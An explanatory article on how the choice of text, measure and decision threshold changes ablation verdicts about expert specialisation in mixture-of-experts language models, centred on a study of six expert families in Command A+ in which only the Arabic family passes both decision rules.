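# How the choice of text, measure and threshold changes the verdict in ablation tests of expert specialisation

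## What it means to call a group of components a module

In an ablation test, researchers disable part of a trained neural network and measure which of its abilities suffer. If one ability gets much worse while the others change little, they call the disabled part a module for that ability. The test suits mixture-of-experts language models because they are already divided into hundreds or thousands of small subnetworks, called experts, which researchers can disable separately. Some experts might plausibly specialise in mathematics or Arabic, for example.

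The result of an ablation test depends on the model and on four choices by the experimenter: the text on which to score the damage, the outcome to measure, the random groups to compare with, and the threshold below which damage elsewhere counts as tolerable. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested six groups of experts in the model Command A+ and found one module under one decision rule and three under another. Claims about modules guide practical work. Engineers prune experts that seem dispensable and edit those that seem to hold a single skill, and safety research such as *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) looks for parts of the model that behave differently when a request is harmful. If a supposed module also serves other capabilities, removing or editing it damages those too.

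### Experts and the router

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which receives a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, transforms it and passes it on. In an ordinary model, every layer applies all its weights to every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of those weights with several blocks called experts and adds a router, a small component that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores.

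Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe the output of such a layer as a weighted sum, which one can write as

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $E_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s output, $k$ is the number of experts that process each token, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight on expert $i$. A softmax over the $k$ highest router scores gives the weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

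Mixtral, for example, has eight experts in each layer and $k = 2$. Suppose that for one token the router gives expert 2 a score of 2.0, expert 5 a score of 1.0, expert 7 a score of 0.6, and the other five lower scores. Only experts 2 and 5 process the token, so expert 7 contributes nothing. Their weights are $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 0.73$ and 0.27, and the layer's output is $0.73\,E_2(x) + 0.27\,E_5(x)$. The next token may go to a different pair, and in the next layer a separate router chooses among eight other experts.

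Mixtral has 32 such layers, so 256 experts in total, and uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Newer models often have more, smaller experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) examines GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer with 4 active, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 with 8 active.

### Why removal says more than routing

An obvious way to look for specialists is to count which experts receive which kind of text, since routing is easy to record. Jiang and colleagues did this for Mixtral and were surprised to find little division by subject. Physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy articles went to the experts in nearly the same proportions. The patterns they did find looked more like syntax. For example, the indentation in computer code repeatedly went to the same experts.

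Even a sharp division by subject would have left open the main question, which is what the model would do without a given expert. A count shows only that a kind of text and an expert go together. Another expert may be able to do the same work, or the original expert's output may make little difference by the time it reaches the last layer. The router may also be responding to something that merely accompanies the subject, such as punctuation or script.

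Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, make the point using Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which distinguishes evidence based on association (what tends to occur with what) from evidence based on intervention (what changes when somebody changes something). Ablation provides the second kind. The researcher runs the same model on the same text twice, once intact and once with the chosen experts disabled. Nothing else differs between the runs, so disabling the experts caused any difference in the output. Engmann and colleagues disable an expert by replacing its output with zero, and they found that routing statistics predicted the resulting damage poorly.

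Salomone and colleagues instead block the chosen experts at the router. In the toy layer, blocking expert 2 would send the token to experts 5 and 7, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The test therefore measures how the model performs when the next-ranked experts replace the blocked ones.

A null result, where performance does not measurably drop after an expert is removed, shows that the model can perform that well on that text without the expert. The expert may still have contributed to the model's performance before it was removed.

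### Units of damage

Showing that a capability got worse requires measuring it. One measure is accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy is close to what users care about, but it is coarse because a correct multiple-choice answer counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.4.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) picks up smaller changes. The researcher runs the model over existing text and records the probability $p$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. NLL is the average of the negative logarithms:

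$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens scored. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, a token at one in a hundred costs 4.61, and a token predicted with certainty costs nothing. Higher is worse.

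Perplexity is $e^{\text{NLL}}$, so adding to NLL multiplies perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. When Salomone and colleagues removed one group of experts, NLL on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats. Since $e^{1.80} \approx 6$, perplexity rose about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49, and the typical probability the model gave the correct next token fell from about 12% to 2%. A rise of 0.10 nats increases perplexity by only about 11%.

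### Three claims that tend to merge

Someone who has run an ablation and seen a capability get worse might go on to assert any of the following:

1. Removing the group harms the capability.
2. Removing the group harms the capability more than removing a random group of the same size would.
3. Removing the group harms the capability and spares the others.

Only the claim about sparing the others is a claim of modularity, because the two weaker claims can also be true of a group that the whole model depends on.

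Disabling part of a network usually does some harm, so harm alone doesn't show that a group of components is a module. In the last layer of OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer and eight active, Engmann and colleagues disabled the two most heavily weighted experts at each sampled position. The average loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.155 nats, but that isn't enough to conclude that those experts form a module for encyclopedia text.

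The comparison with random groups controls for that kind of general damage. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, ranked OLMoE's experts by how much they contributed when the model was fine-tuned on speech from patients with two language disorders, Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. They then scrambled the weights of up to 2% of the experts and gave the model a text version of a clinical aphasia test. Scores fell further when they scrambled the top-ranked experts than when they scrambled the same number at random, which is good evidence that the top-ranked experts matter. But the score combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a lower total cannot show that one of these abilities was damaged while another was spared. To distinguish the two disorders, Wang and colleagues rely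 on how fast the total falls and on sample replies, which are weaker evidence.

To show that a removal spared a model's other capabilities, a researcher has to measure them, especially when the removal has a large effect. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) studies how well a model's internal activity predicts recordings from human brains. Removing a core set of parameters made the predictions worse, but it also raised perplexity enormously. The paper acknowledges that the worse predictions could partly reflect general damage to the model, and that its random-removal control makes this less plausible but doesn't rule it out. It suggests comparing removals that do equal overall harm and differ only in which parameters they hit.

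### The precedent in brain injury

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. When an injury to one brain area impairs one function and leaves another intact, they call it a single dissociation. But the impaired function may simply be the more demanding one, and so the first to fail after any injury. To address this, they look for a double dissociation, which Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, define as a case where lesion A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and lesion B impairs function 2 but not function 1. Their standard example is speech production, which suffers after damage to Broca's area, and speech comprehension, which suffers after damage to Wernicke's area.

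Many researchers took a double dissociation as proof of separate modules, an inference that critics have disputed for decades. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words in an artificial network that had no separate part for either. Damage to one pathway impaired mainly abstract words and damage to another mainly concrete words, yet individual random lesions to either pathway could produce either deficit. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot be used as a general principle for discovering modules, though he allows that even a single dissociation can rule out whole classes of theory.

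Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed the difficulty using a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early video game console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two. Some of these 385 were necessary for only one game. Each serves an elementary operation, such as adding two bits, that one game needed at start-up and the others did not, but a researcher relying on ablation alone would conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

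In an ablation test, a "module" is a group of components whose removal breaks one capability on the researcher's list and leaves the others intact. The verdict could change if the researcher added more capabilities to the list.

### Reading a verdict from a table

Researchers arrange the results in a grid. Each row is a family, a group of experts that they assume serve one capability or language and that they remove together. Each column is an axis, one capability or language on which they measure the damage. The numbers below are invented and give the rise in NLL, in nats. The bold diagonal shows the on-target effects, the damage that removing each family does to its own axis, and the other cells show the off-target effects.

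| Family removed | French | Mathematics | Code | Selectivity ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | **1.20** | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | module |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.40 | not a module |
| Code | 0.01 | 0.03 | **0.12** | 0.25 | not a module |
| *Usual upper limit for random groups* | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | | |
| *Choice that enters here* | text, measure | text, measure | text, measure | threshold | random comparison, threshold |

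A family counts as a module in the table if its bold number is higher than the random limit in the same column and its selectivity ratio is at most one third. The selectivity ratio is the largest off-target effect in the row divided by the bold number, so a lower ratio means the family is more selective. The one-third threshold is the one Salomone and colleagues use.

The French family meets both criteria. Removing the mathematics family damages mathematics far more than removing random groups does, but it also harms code by 0.24 nats, and the ratio of 0.40 is too high. The code family has an acceptable ratio but fails because removing a random group can harm code more than removing the code family does. French and mathematics form a double dissociation, because removing either family hurts its own axis and has little effect on the other's. The mathematics family still fails because a double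 dissociation concerns only two functions, while the verdict here depends on the whole row, including the damage to code.

All three verdicts could change with no change to the model. Raising the bar from one third to one half would make the mathematics family a module. Scoring code by accuracy might do the same, since a loss of 0.24 nats could leave every test program running correctly and so produce no off-target effect. The code family would pass if a different draw of random groups put the limit for code at 0.10. If the code sample came from programmers who write their comments in French, the damage of 0.18 in the top row might well be 0.50. The ratio would then rise to 0.42, above the one-third bar, and the French family would fail.

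## A test case: six expert families in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues ran this kind of test on Command A+, a large model from Cohere, and posted the results as a preprint on 25 June 2026. The three authors work at Transformer Lab, which develops open-source software for machine learning. They removed six families of experts, one family at a time, and several of their verdicts changed when they changed the text, the measure or the decision rule. This section describes the design and the main results, and later sections examine each reversal.

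### The model

Cohere (2026) released Command A+ on 20 May 2026, about five weeks before the preprint, with weights that anyone can download. Salomone and colleagues mainly tested Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* build. Its model card lists 218 billion parameters, of which the model uses 25 billion for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 128 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. A further expert, called the shared expert, processes every token. The model has roughly 4,000 routed experts across its 32 layers. Cohere trained it on 48 languages, including the three that have an expert family in the study.

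Cohere publishes the model in three builds with different numerical precision, and the choice of build could affect the results. The main runs used a build that stores the experts' weights, and the numbers that pass through them, in four bits instead of sixteen. This lets the model fit on a single high-end GPU, and the full study took less than 30 hours of GPU time. But the coarser rounding might blur the differences between experts, making a family that is selective at full precision look mixed. This is less of a worry because Cohere compressed only the experts and left the routers alone. Salomone and colleagues also reran the ablations at full precision and again found Arabic to be a module.

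### Drawing up the families

To find candidate specialists, Salomone and colleagues ran labelled text through the model and compiled an atlas of each expert's routing mass in every layer, meaning its share of the routing on each kind of text. The atlas showed little sign of a clean division. About 64 of the 128 experts carried 62% of the routing, compared with the 50% they would carry if the routers spread tokens evenly. The top experts for one language overlapped only slightly more with those for another language (0.49) than with those for a capability such as mathematics (0.40), where overlap is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either.

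They then ranked the experts by lift, which picks out different experts than routing mass would. In an invented example, one expert receives 1.5% of the routing on Arabic text and 1.4% on text in general, while another receives 1.2% on Arabic and 0.3% in general. The first handles more Arabic, but its share of text in general is nearly as high, so its lift is about 1.1. The second has a lift of 4 and is the better candidate for an Arabic family.

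Each family consists of the 16 experts with the highest lift for its kind of text, excluding the shared expert. Three families represent capabilities (mathematics, code and "general", which covers broad knowledge and reasoning) and three represent languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish). Salomone and colleagues fixed the membership of all six, and the axis each should affect, before removing any experts. Without that step, researchers could try many groups and report only those whose removal happened to give a tidy result. They also used separate runs to set the one-third selectivity bar and the random comparison method in advance. The preprint cites no public registry entry, so readers must rely on the authors' account of the timing and on the frozen list of families in the released data.

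A family appears to be a single list of 16 expert numbers that applies in every layer, since Salomone and colleagues report that the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86 without naming a layer. If so, removing a family blocks 16 experts in each of 32 layers, or 512 separate subnetworks. The numbers are only labels, so expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. *Omni-Router*, a study of speech-recognition models, found that expert selection in most layers correlates only weakly with selection in other layers. If Command A+ behaves the same way, the Arabic list, for example, probably includes some numbers that correspond to Arabic-favouring experts in a few layers and to unrelated experts in the rest. Removing those unrelated experts would harm performance on other axes and make the family look less selective than a list drawn up layer by layer.

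### Removing a family and scoring the damage

Salomone and colleagues removed a family while the model was running, without retraining it. In every layer they set the router's scores for the family's 16 experts to minus infinity, so the router had to pick its eight from the remaining 112. When they checked the block, experts that had been receiving thousands of tokens received none.

They did the same with about ten groups of 16 experts drawn at random. For each axis, the null band is the average damage from these groups plus two standard deviations, which serves as the upper limit for random groups. The band is rough because it is based on only ten or so draws, and they warn that it is not a formal significance test.

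They scored the damage with four measures:

- **Task accuracy.** The model solved 25 mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, 60 programming exercises from HumanEval and 80 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers a range of academic subjects.
- **Problem-text NLL.** They scored the wording of the problems themselves.
- **Solution NLL.** They scored the text of the correct answer instead.
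- **Per-language NLL.** They scored ordinary text in a given language.

For the languages, they used both FLoRes-200, a set of passages translated into some 200 languages, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The main verdicts come from the Wikipedia articles.

Salomone and colleagues use two decision rules. The point rule applies the two criteria from the invented example of French, mathematics and code to the measured effects. The on-target effect must exceed the null band, and the worst off-target effect must be less than a third of the on-target effect. The interval rule applies the same tests to the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals. The low end of the on-target effect must exceed the null band, and the high end of the worst off-target effect must be less than a third of that low end. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the scored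 items at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the effect each time. They describe the point rule as the one they registered in advance, but base their headline on the stricter interval rule.

### The results

All effects in the table are rises in NLL, in nats. Salomone and colleagues report all the figures except the selectivity ratios, which were calculated from the rounded effects.

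| Family removed | On-target effect [95% interval] | Null band | Worst off-target effect | Selectivity ratio | Point rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 [1.73, 1.86] | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | module | module |
| Spanish | 1.29 [1.23, 1.36] | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | module, by 0.002 | not a module |
| Chinese | 0.63 [0.59, 0.67] | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | not a module | not a module |
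| Mathematics | 0.37 [0.33, 0.41] | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | module | not a module |
| Code | 0.49 [0.39, 0.61] | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | not a module, by 0.009 | not a module |
| General | 0.10 [0.05, 0.16] | 0.19 | none given | – | not a module | not a module |

The Chinese row is a good example to learn from because its verdict is clear. Removing the Chinese family raised NLL on Chinese text by 0.63 nats, which increases perplexity by almost 90%. The interval runs from 0.59 to 0.67, so the estimate would probably change little with another sample of Chinese articles. Removing random groups of the same size usually raised NLL on Chinese by no more than 0.42 nats, which is below even the low end of the interval, so the family matters more to Chinese than 16 arbitrary experts would. But removing it also raised NLL on English by 0.37 nats, and the bar allows only a third of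 0.63, or 0.21. The family therefore fails the point rule on selectivity, so it also fails the stricter interval rule.

The general family fails at the earlier step. Removing it did some harm, since the interval lies above zero, but removing random groups could do more. The preprint's abstract claims a real causal effect for every family, while its results section excludes the general family. The figures in the table support the results section.

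Salomone and colleagues scored each language family only against other languages and each capability family only against other capabilities, so the off-target column shows the worst effect within the same category. The Arabic row, for example, shows what happened to English, Spanish and Chinese text but not to mathematics or code. A family could pass both rules and still seriously damage performance in the other category.

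The two halves of the table also use different kinds of text. The language rows use Wikipedia articles, while the capability rows appear to use NLL on solutions to benchmark problems. Mathematics, code and general had no second body of text as a check.

### The Arabic family

Arabic is the only family that passes both rules. The rise of 1.80 nats on Arabic Wikipedia (interval 1.73 to 1.86) is the sixfold increase in perplexity mentioned earlier, from 8.2 to 49. The rise is nearly three times the null band of 0.64, well beyond what removing 16 random experts would normally cause.

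The largest effect on another language was 0.43 nats, on English, which is below the point rule's limit of 0.60. Under the interval rule, the high end of the English effect must be below a third of the low end of the Arabic effect, which was 1.73, so the limit is about 0.58. Salomone and colleagues don't print the interval for English, but they report that the family passed. They also found the family selective on the FLoRes-200 passages, so the verdict is the same on both corpora.

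Removing the Arabic family also raised loss on English text by 0.43 nats. That increases perplexity by about 54%, which is a lot for a language that the removal is not supposed to harm. Much of this may be the general effect of losing an eighth of the experts in every layer. On the three languages with a published null band, removing random groups could raise loss by between 0.42 and 0.64 nats, so the rise on English may be unremarkable, but it is hard to tell without a band for English. The result supports the claim that the Arabic family matters far more to Arabic than to the other languages in the test, but not the stronger claim that the other languages can do without it.

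The Arabic result also depends on NLL alone. Salomone and colleagues tried measuring accuracy in each language on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test built on the FLoRes-200 passages, but scores were so near the maximum that they treated the test as uninformative. They recommend that nobody trust a modularity claim unless it holds on an independent corpus, under a strict statistical rule and on more than one measure. Their own best case meets only the first two conditions. A sixfold rise in perplexity probably makes the model less useful to Arabic speakers, but they haven't measured that effect.

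Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because its distinct script and vocabulary make its tokens easy for the routers to separate, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share much of their computation. This explanation is plausible for Arabic and for Spanish, which shares an alphabet and many words with other European languages. It fits Chinese poorly, since Chinese also has its own script but has one of the least selective families in the table. In their discussion of limits, they concede that a single surviving module can't show which languages form modules or what is special about Arabic.

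Results from other models give some idea of how large the Arabic effect is. In *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models on multilingual text that was less than 1% Swahili. In a model trained in the ordinary way, disabling the four experts used most for Swahili raised the loss on Swahili (the same quantity as NLL) by 9.3%. They trained another version with a small bonus in the router that steered Swahili towards four designated experts. Disabling those four raised the loss by 107.1%.

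On the same scale, the Arabic effect in Command A+ is a rise of roughly 85%, much closer to the effect in the model with deliberate specialisation than in the ordinary one. However, Tarun and colleagues disabled about 3% of the experts, while Salomone and colleagues blocked 12.5%. The two teams also picked their experts differently, by amount of use in the ordinary Swahili model and by lift in Command A+, so the comparison can't settle whether Command A+ is unusually specialised. It does show that a language can depend heavily on a small set of experts when training encourages this, and that without such training, the experts a language uses most may matter little to it.

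Another experiment in Command A+ also distinguishes how heavily experts are used from how important they are. Salomone and colleagues blocked increasing numbers of the experts that the model uses heavily on all kinds of text, up to 32. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by about 11 percentage points in total, or roughly nine of the 80 questions. They conclude that this shared core is largely redundant, meaning that other experts can take over most of its work. The exact loss is uncertain with only 80 questions, but accuracy clearly did not collapse.

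### Conclusions, limits and reception

Salomone and colleagues conclude that robust modules are rare in Command A+ and that only the Arabic family qualifies as one. They make no claim about how common modules are in other models, but they warn that, in general, an ablation verdict isn't reliable until the researcher has controlled the corpus, the measure and the statistical rule.

The study supports its warning about measurement better than its count of modules. One model is enough to show that a verdict can change with the measurement, but to show that modules are rare, one would want many models and many families. This study tests six families in one model and uses Qwen3-30B-A3B only to check that the method can detect structure when it exists. It covers four of the 48 languages, counting English, and leaves out skills such as retrieval and tool use, as well as safety-related behaviour.

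All the runs use a single random seed. The bootstrap intervals reflect the variation from sampling items but not the variation between seeds, which would require repeated runs to measure. The accuracy samples are so small that one mathematics problem is worth four percentage points, and the standard errors on accuracy range from about 3 to 10 points.

The work is a preprint, and there appears to be no published reply to it or replication on Command A+. The authors have released the routing atlas, the frozen list of families, the ablation results and a ledger that traces each reported number to its source, so anyone could recalculate the verdicts under a different selectivity bar. Repeating the ablations is harder, because the software that blocks the experts and scores the model is available only on request.

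Work on other models is consistent with weak specialisation at the level of whole experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (ACL main conference, 2026) reports a "standing committee" of experts that handles reasoning structure and syntax whatever the subject, while peripheral experts handle domain knowledge. It concludes that specialisation is much less widespread than researchers commonly believe.

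Two studies suggest that researchers may have been looking for specialisation at the wrong scale. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) attached short descriptions to the features that each expert responds to and found specialists in narrower fields than "code" or "mathematics". One expert dealt mostly with Java and another with web pages. In mathematics, one concentrated on geometry and another on arithmetic and polynomials. A language model judged that 86.7% of the Java expert's descriptions matched its theme. These results are evidence about what experts respond to, but they don't establish what the model would lose without them. If Command A+ has a similar division, its code family may be a collection of smaller specialists, and a test with one broad code axis would miss any selectivity they have.

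Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied the individual neurons inside experts. In six models, none of them Command A+, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution on text from a given domain and kept the top 6.25%. The selected neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same domain, and by 15% to 24% between samples from different domains. The neurons that belonged to a single domain were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also held neurons for other domains.

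That arrangement would produce results much like the ones in Command A+. Removing 16 experts would remove many of the neurons that a domain depends on, so it would harm that domain more than removing random groups of experts would. It would also remove neurons that other domains need, so the family would fail on selectivity. A family of experts can therefore fail the test even if the model has specialised parts, provided that those parts are smaller than an expert.

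*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a modular organisation at that smaller scale. The researchers picked the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most on one task and replaced their activity with their activity on an alternative input. They then compared the loss of accuracy on tasks from the same cognitive domain with the loss on tasks from other domains. They left out the task used to pick the neurons, since damage there would prove little. Their study differs from the Command A+ study in the size of the parts, how they were chosen and how they were disabled, so the two results don't contradict each other.

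## Choosing the group and the way it is removed

Before scoring the damage, a researcher has to choose which experts to remove and how to remove them. Either choice can change the verdict, even if the text, measure and threshold stay the same.

### Ranking experts by ratio or by difference

Lift, which Salomone and colleagues used to draw up their families, is a ratio of routing shares. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, used a difference instead. Their score for expert $k$ is

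$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}\frac{a_{i,k}}{L_i} \;-\; \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j=1}^{N_2}\frac{a_{j,k}}{L_j}$$

Here $a_{i,k}$ is the number of tokens in passage $i$ that the router sent to expert $k$, and $L_i$ is the length of the passage in tokens. The left-hand average covers $N_1$ passages in the language or subject of interest. The right-hand average covers $N_2$ passages of baseline text, taken from FLoRes-200. An expert counts as specialised if its score is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, the expert's average share of tokens must be more than 30 percentage points higher on the text of interest than on the baseline text.

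Suppose a router sends 8% of Arabic tokens and 2% of other tokens to expert A, and 90% of Arabic tokens and 50% of other tokens to expert B. Expert A has a lift of 4 and a difference of 0.06, while expert B has a lift of 1.8 and a difference of 0.40. Ranking by lift puts A first, but a cut-off of 0.3 on the difference selects only B. Removing B would probably harm both Arabic and other text more than removing A would, since half of all other tokens use B. A group chosen by difference could therefore fail a selectivity test that a group chosen by lift would pass.

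Fixing the size of the group can bring in experts that are not specialised. Salomone and colleagues put 16 experts in every family. If only five experts clearly favour mathematics, the other 11 in that family have little preference, and removing them does general damage. A cut-off keeps such experts out but can leave a very small group. With a cut-off of 0.3, Bandarkar and colleagues found nine mathematics experts among the 512 experts in the middle 16 layers of GPT-OSS-20B.

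Both teams studied Qwen3-30B-A3B. With cut-offs of 0.3 or more, Bandarkar and colleagues found no expert in this model or three others that specialised in both a non-English language and either mathematics or medicine. Salomone and colleagues compared lists of top experts in the same model and found an average overlap of 0.19 between languages and tasks, compared with 0.60 between two languages. Both results suggest a real separation between language experts and task experts, but the finding of no overlap holds only for a strict cut-off. The teams also used different texts, so the selection rule may not explain the whole difference between their results.

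Lift also excludes experts that several kinds of text share. In Command A+, the lists of top experts for two languages overlap by 0.49 on average. The Arabic and Spanish families, which Salomone and colleagues chose by lift, have only two of their 16 experts in common, an overlap of 0.067. Two lists of 16 drawn at random from 128 would share $16 \times 16 / 128 = 2$ experts on average, so these families overlap no more than expected by chance. The Arabic family is best understood as the experts distinctive to Arabic, and the model may need many others to process Arabic text.

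### Selecting and testing on the same text

Experts chosen for their high scores on a sample of text score high partly because of quirks in that sample. Suppose that none of 128 experts prefers Arabic, so every true lift is 1, and that sampling noise spreads the measured lifts around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 16 highest measured lifts will average about 1.16, but on fresh text the same experts will average about 1. A researcher who checked them on the original sample would see a preference that doesn't exist. Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping.

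In an ablation test the inflation is less direct, because the researcher selects experts by their routing and then scores something else, such as NLL. But peculiarities of the text sample can still distort the result. If the Arabic sample consists mostly of football reports, the top experts may include several that deal with sport. Removing them worsens the model's score on the sample, and the researcher mistakes this for damage to its Arabic.

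The remedy is to choose the experts on a selection corpus and score the damage on a separate evaluation corpus. Splitting one collection at random is enough to guard against the quirks of individual passages, but not against quirks that both halves share. If every Arabic passage comes from a sports site, for example, the football experts will look like Arabic experts in both halves. Salomone and colleagues scored their main language results on Wikipedia articles they hadn't used to choose the families, which protects against both problems.

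Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, searched for where the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B recalls facts. They used one set of examples to choose layer 44, then held-out examples to identify expert 69 within that layer. Because the two sets were separate, chance patterns in the examples used to choose the layer could not also affect the choice of expert within it.

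The size of an effect may depend on how closely the text used to select experts matches the text used to test them. Bandarkar and colleagues nudged routers towards the experts that a model uses for a task in English and measured accuracy in other languages. In mathematics, where the selection text came from the same source as the English version of the test, average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in the three models. In medicine, where the texts shared only a broad subject, it rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the looser match explains the smaller gains. This is weak evidence, since mathematics and medicine differ in many other ways and the experiment boosted experts instead of removing them.

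### Whether routing predicts damage

Selecting by lift or by frequency assumes that the experts a router favours are the ones the model depends on. Engmann and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used four statistics that engineers consult to decide which experts to prune: how often the router selects an expert, how large the expert's output is, how much that output varies, and how much weight the router gives the expert when selected.

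For each statistic, they sampled 200 positions in Wikipedia text. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, zeroed the output of the top-ranked one and recorded the change in loss. They then did the same with the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic tracks importance, zeroing the top-ranked expert should increase the loss more, on average, than zeroing the bottom-ranked one. They repeated this for five layers in each model, which gave 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

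None of the 60 showed a reliable effect, meaning one that passed two significance tests, a t-test and a Wilcoxon test (which extreme values affect less), with thresholds tightened to allow for the number of comparisons. Engmann and colleagues express the difference as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across positions. It was below 0.23 in every case, and for a given statistic it was often positive in one layer and negative in the next.

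Engmann and colleagues report one exception, for the weight that the router gives each expert at the token in question, rather than an average over text. In the last layer of OLMoE, zeroing the expert with the highest weight hurt performance more than zeroing the one with the lowest, with $d = 0.231$ (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37) and a t-test p-value of 0.0013. They treat this as proof that their method could detect an effect of that size, and so that the 60 null results aren't just due to small samples.

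The exception's Wilcoxon p-value is 0.019, which misses the tightened threshold of 0.01. The study dismissed a nearly identical result in Qwen1.5-MoE ($d = 0.222$, t-test p-value 0.002) because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036, and by the same standard the exception fails too. With 200 positions, a true $d$ of 0.2 would pass the tightened t-test used for the 60 combinations less than half the time. The study is good evidence that none of the four statistics strongly predicts the damage at a single token, but it could easily have missed weak effects.

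These null results are compatible with the Command A+ results because the two studies asked different questions. Engmann and colleagues asked which of the experts active at one token matters most to that token. Salomone and colleagues asked, for example, whether 16 experts that handle an unusual amount of Arabic matter more to Arabic than 16 arbitrary experts do, and five of their six families passed that comparison. Lift can therefore find groups that matter, but it was much less useful for identifying which groups would be selective, since the mathematics and code families had high lift and still failed the stricter rule.

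Salomone and colleagues also see a loose link between a family's lift and the size of its on-target effect. They say that Arabic and mathematics, the two families with the highest lift, had the strongest effects. But in their main results, the effect for mathematics is 0.37 nats, which is smaller than the effects for Spanish, Chinese and code.

### Experts that every kind of text uses

Ranking by lift leaves out the experts that a router uses heavily on everything. Blocking up to 32 such experts in Command A+ lowered its MMLU-Pro score by only about 11 percentage points. *The Illusion of Specialization* reports far worse damage in DeepSeek-V2-Lite from suppressing "standing committees", groups of two to five experts per layer that rank near the top on nearly every subject. Suppressing the committee in a single layer cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 39% to 12% for an early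 layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late layer.

Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek-V2-Lite concentrates its routing much more than Command A+. In one of its middle layers, three of the 64 experts receive 61% of the routing, whereas in Command A+ the top 64 or so of 128 experts receive 62%. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the committee study records the routing at the last token of each question, just before the model answers. Measuring at that token may also have picked out experts that matter for producing an answer in the right form.

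When the researchers suppressed the late-layer committee, the share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 3% to 38%, and it got only about 5% of the rest right. A model that had only lost its knowledge should get about 25% right by guessing among the four options, so the removal probably disrupted how the model responds as well as what it knows.

The design also doesn't show whether the committee matters more than other experts. The researchers used MMLU both to find the committees and to score the damage, and they acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare removing the committees with removing other experts. Suppressing three or four random experts that are active at the same tokens might have done almost as much damage.

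### Expert numbers and layers

The committees are relevant to a problem with the Command A+ families, because even the experts with the most general role have different numbers in different layers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the committee consists of experts 7, 13, 22 and 42 in layer 3, experts 28, 43 and 54 in layer 11, and experts 4, 14, 47 and 61 in layer 19. No number appears in more than one of these layers, and the same is true of the sample layers that *The Illusion of Specialization* lists for OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

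Salomone and colleagues seem to have blocked experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer of Command A+. If so, the verdict depends partly on arbitrary numbering. Swapping experts 30 and 31 in a single layer, along with the router rows that score them, would not change the model's output for any text. But a list containing 30 and not 31 would then remove a different expert in that layer, so the measured damage could change.

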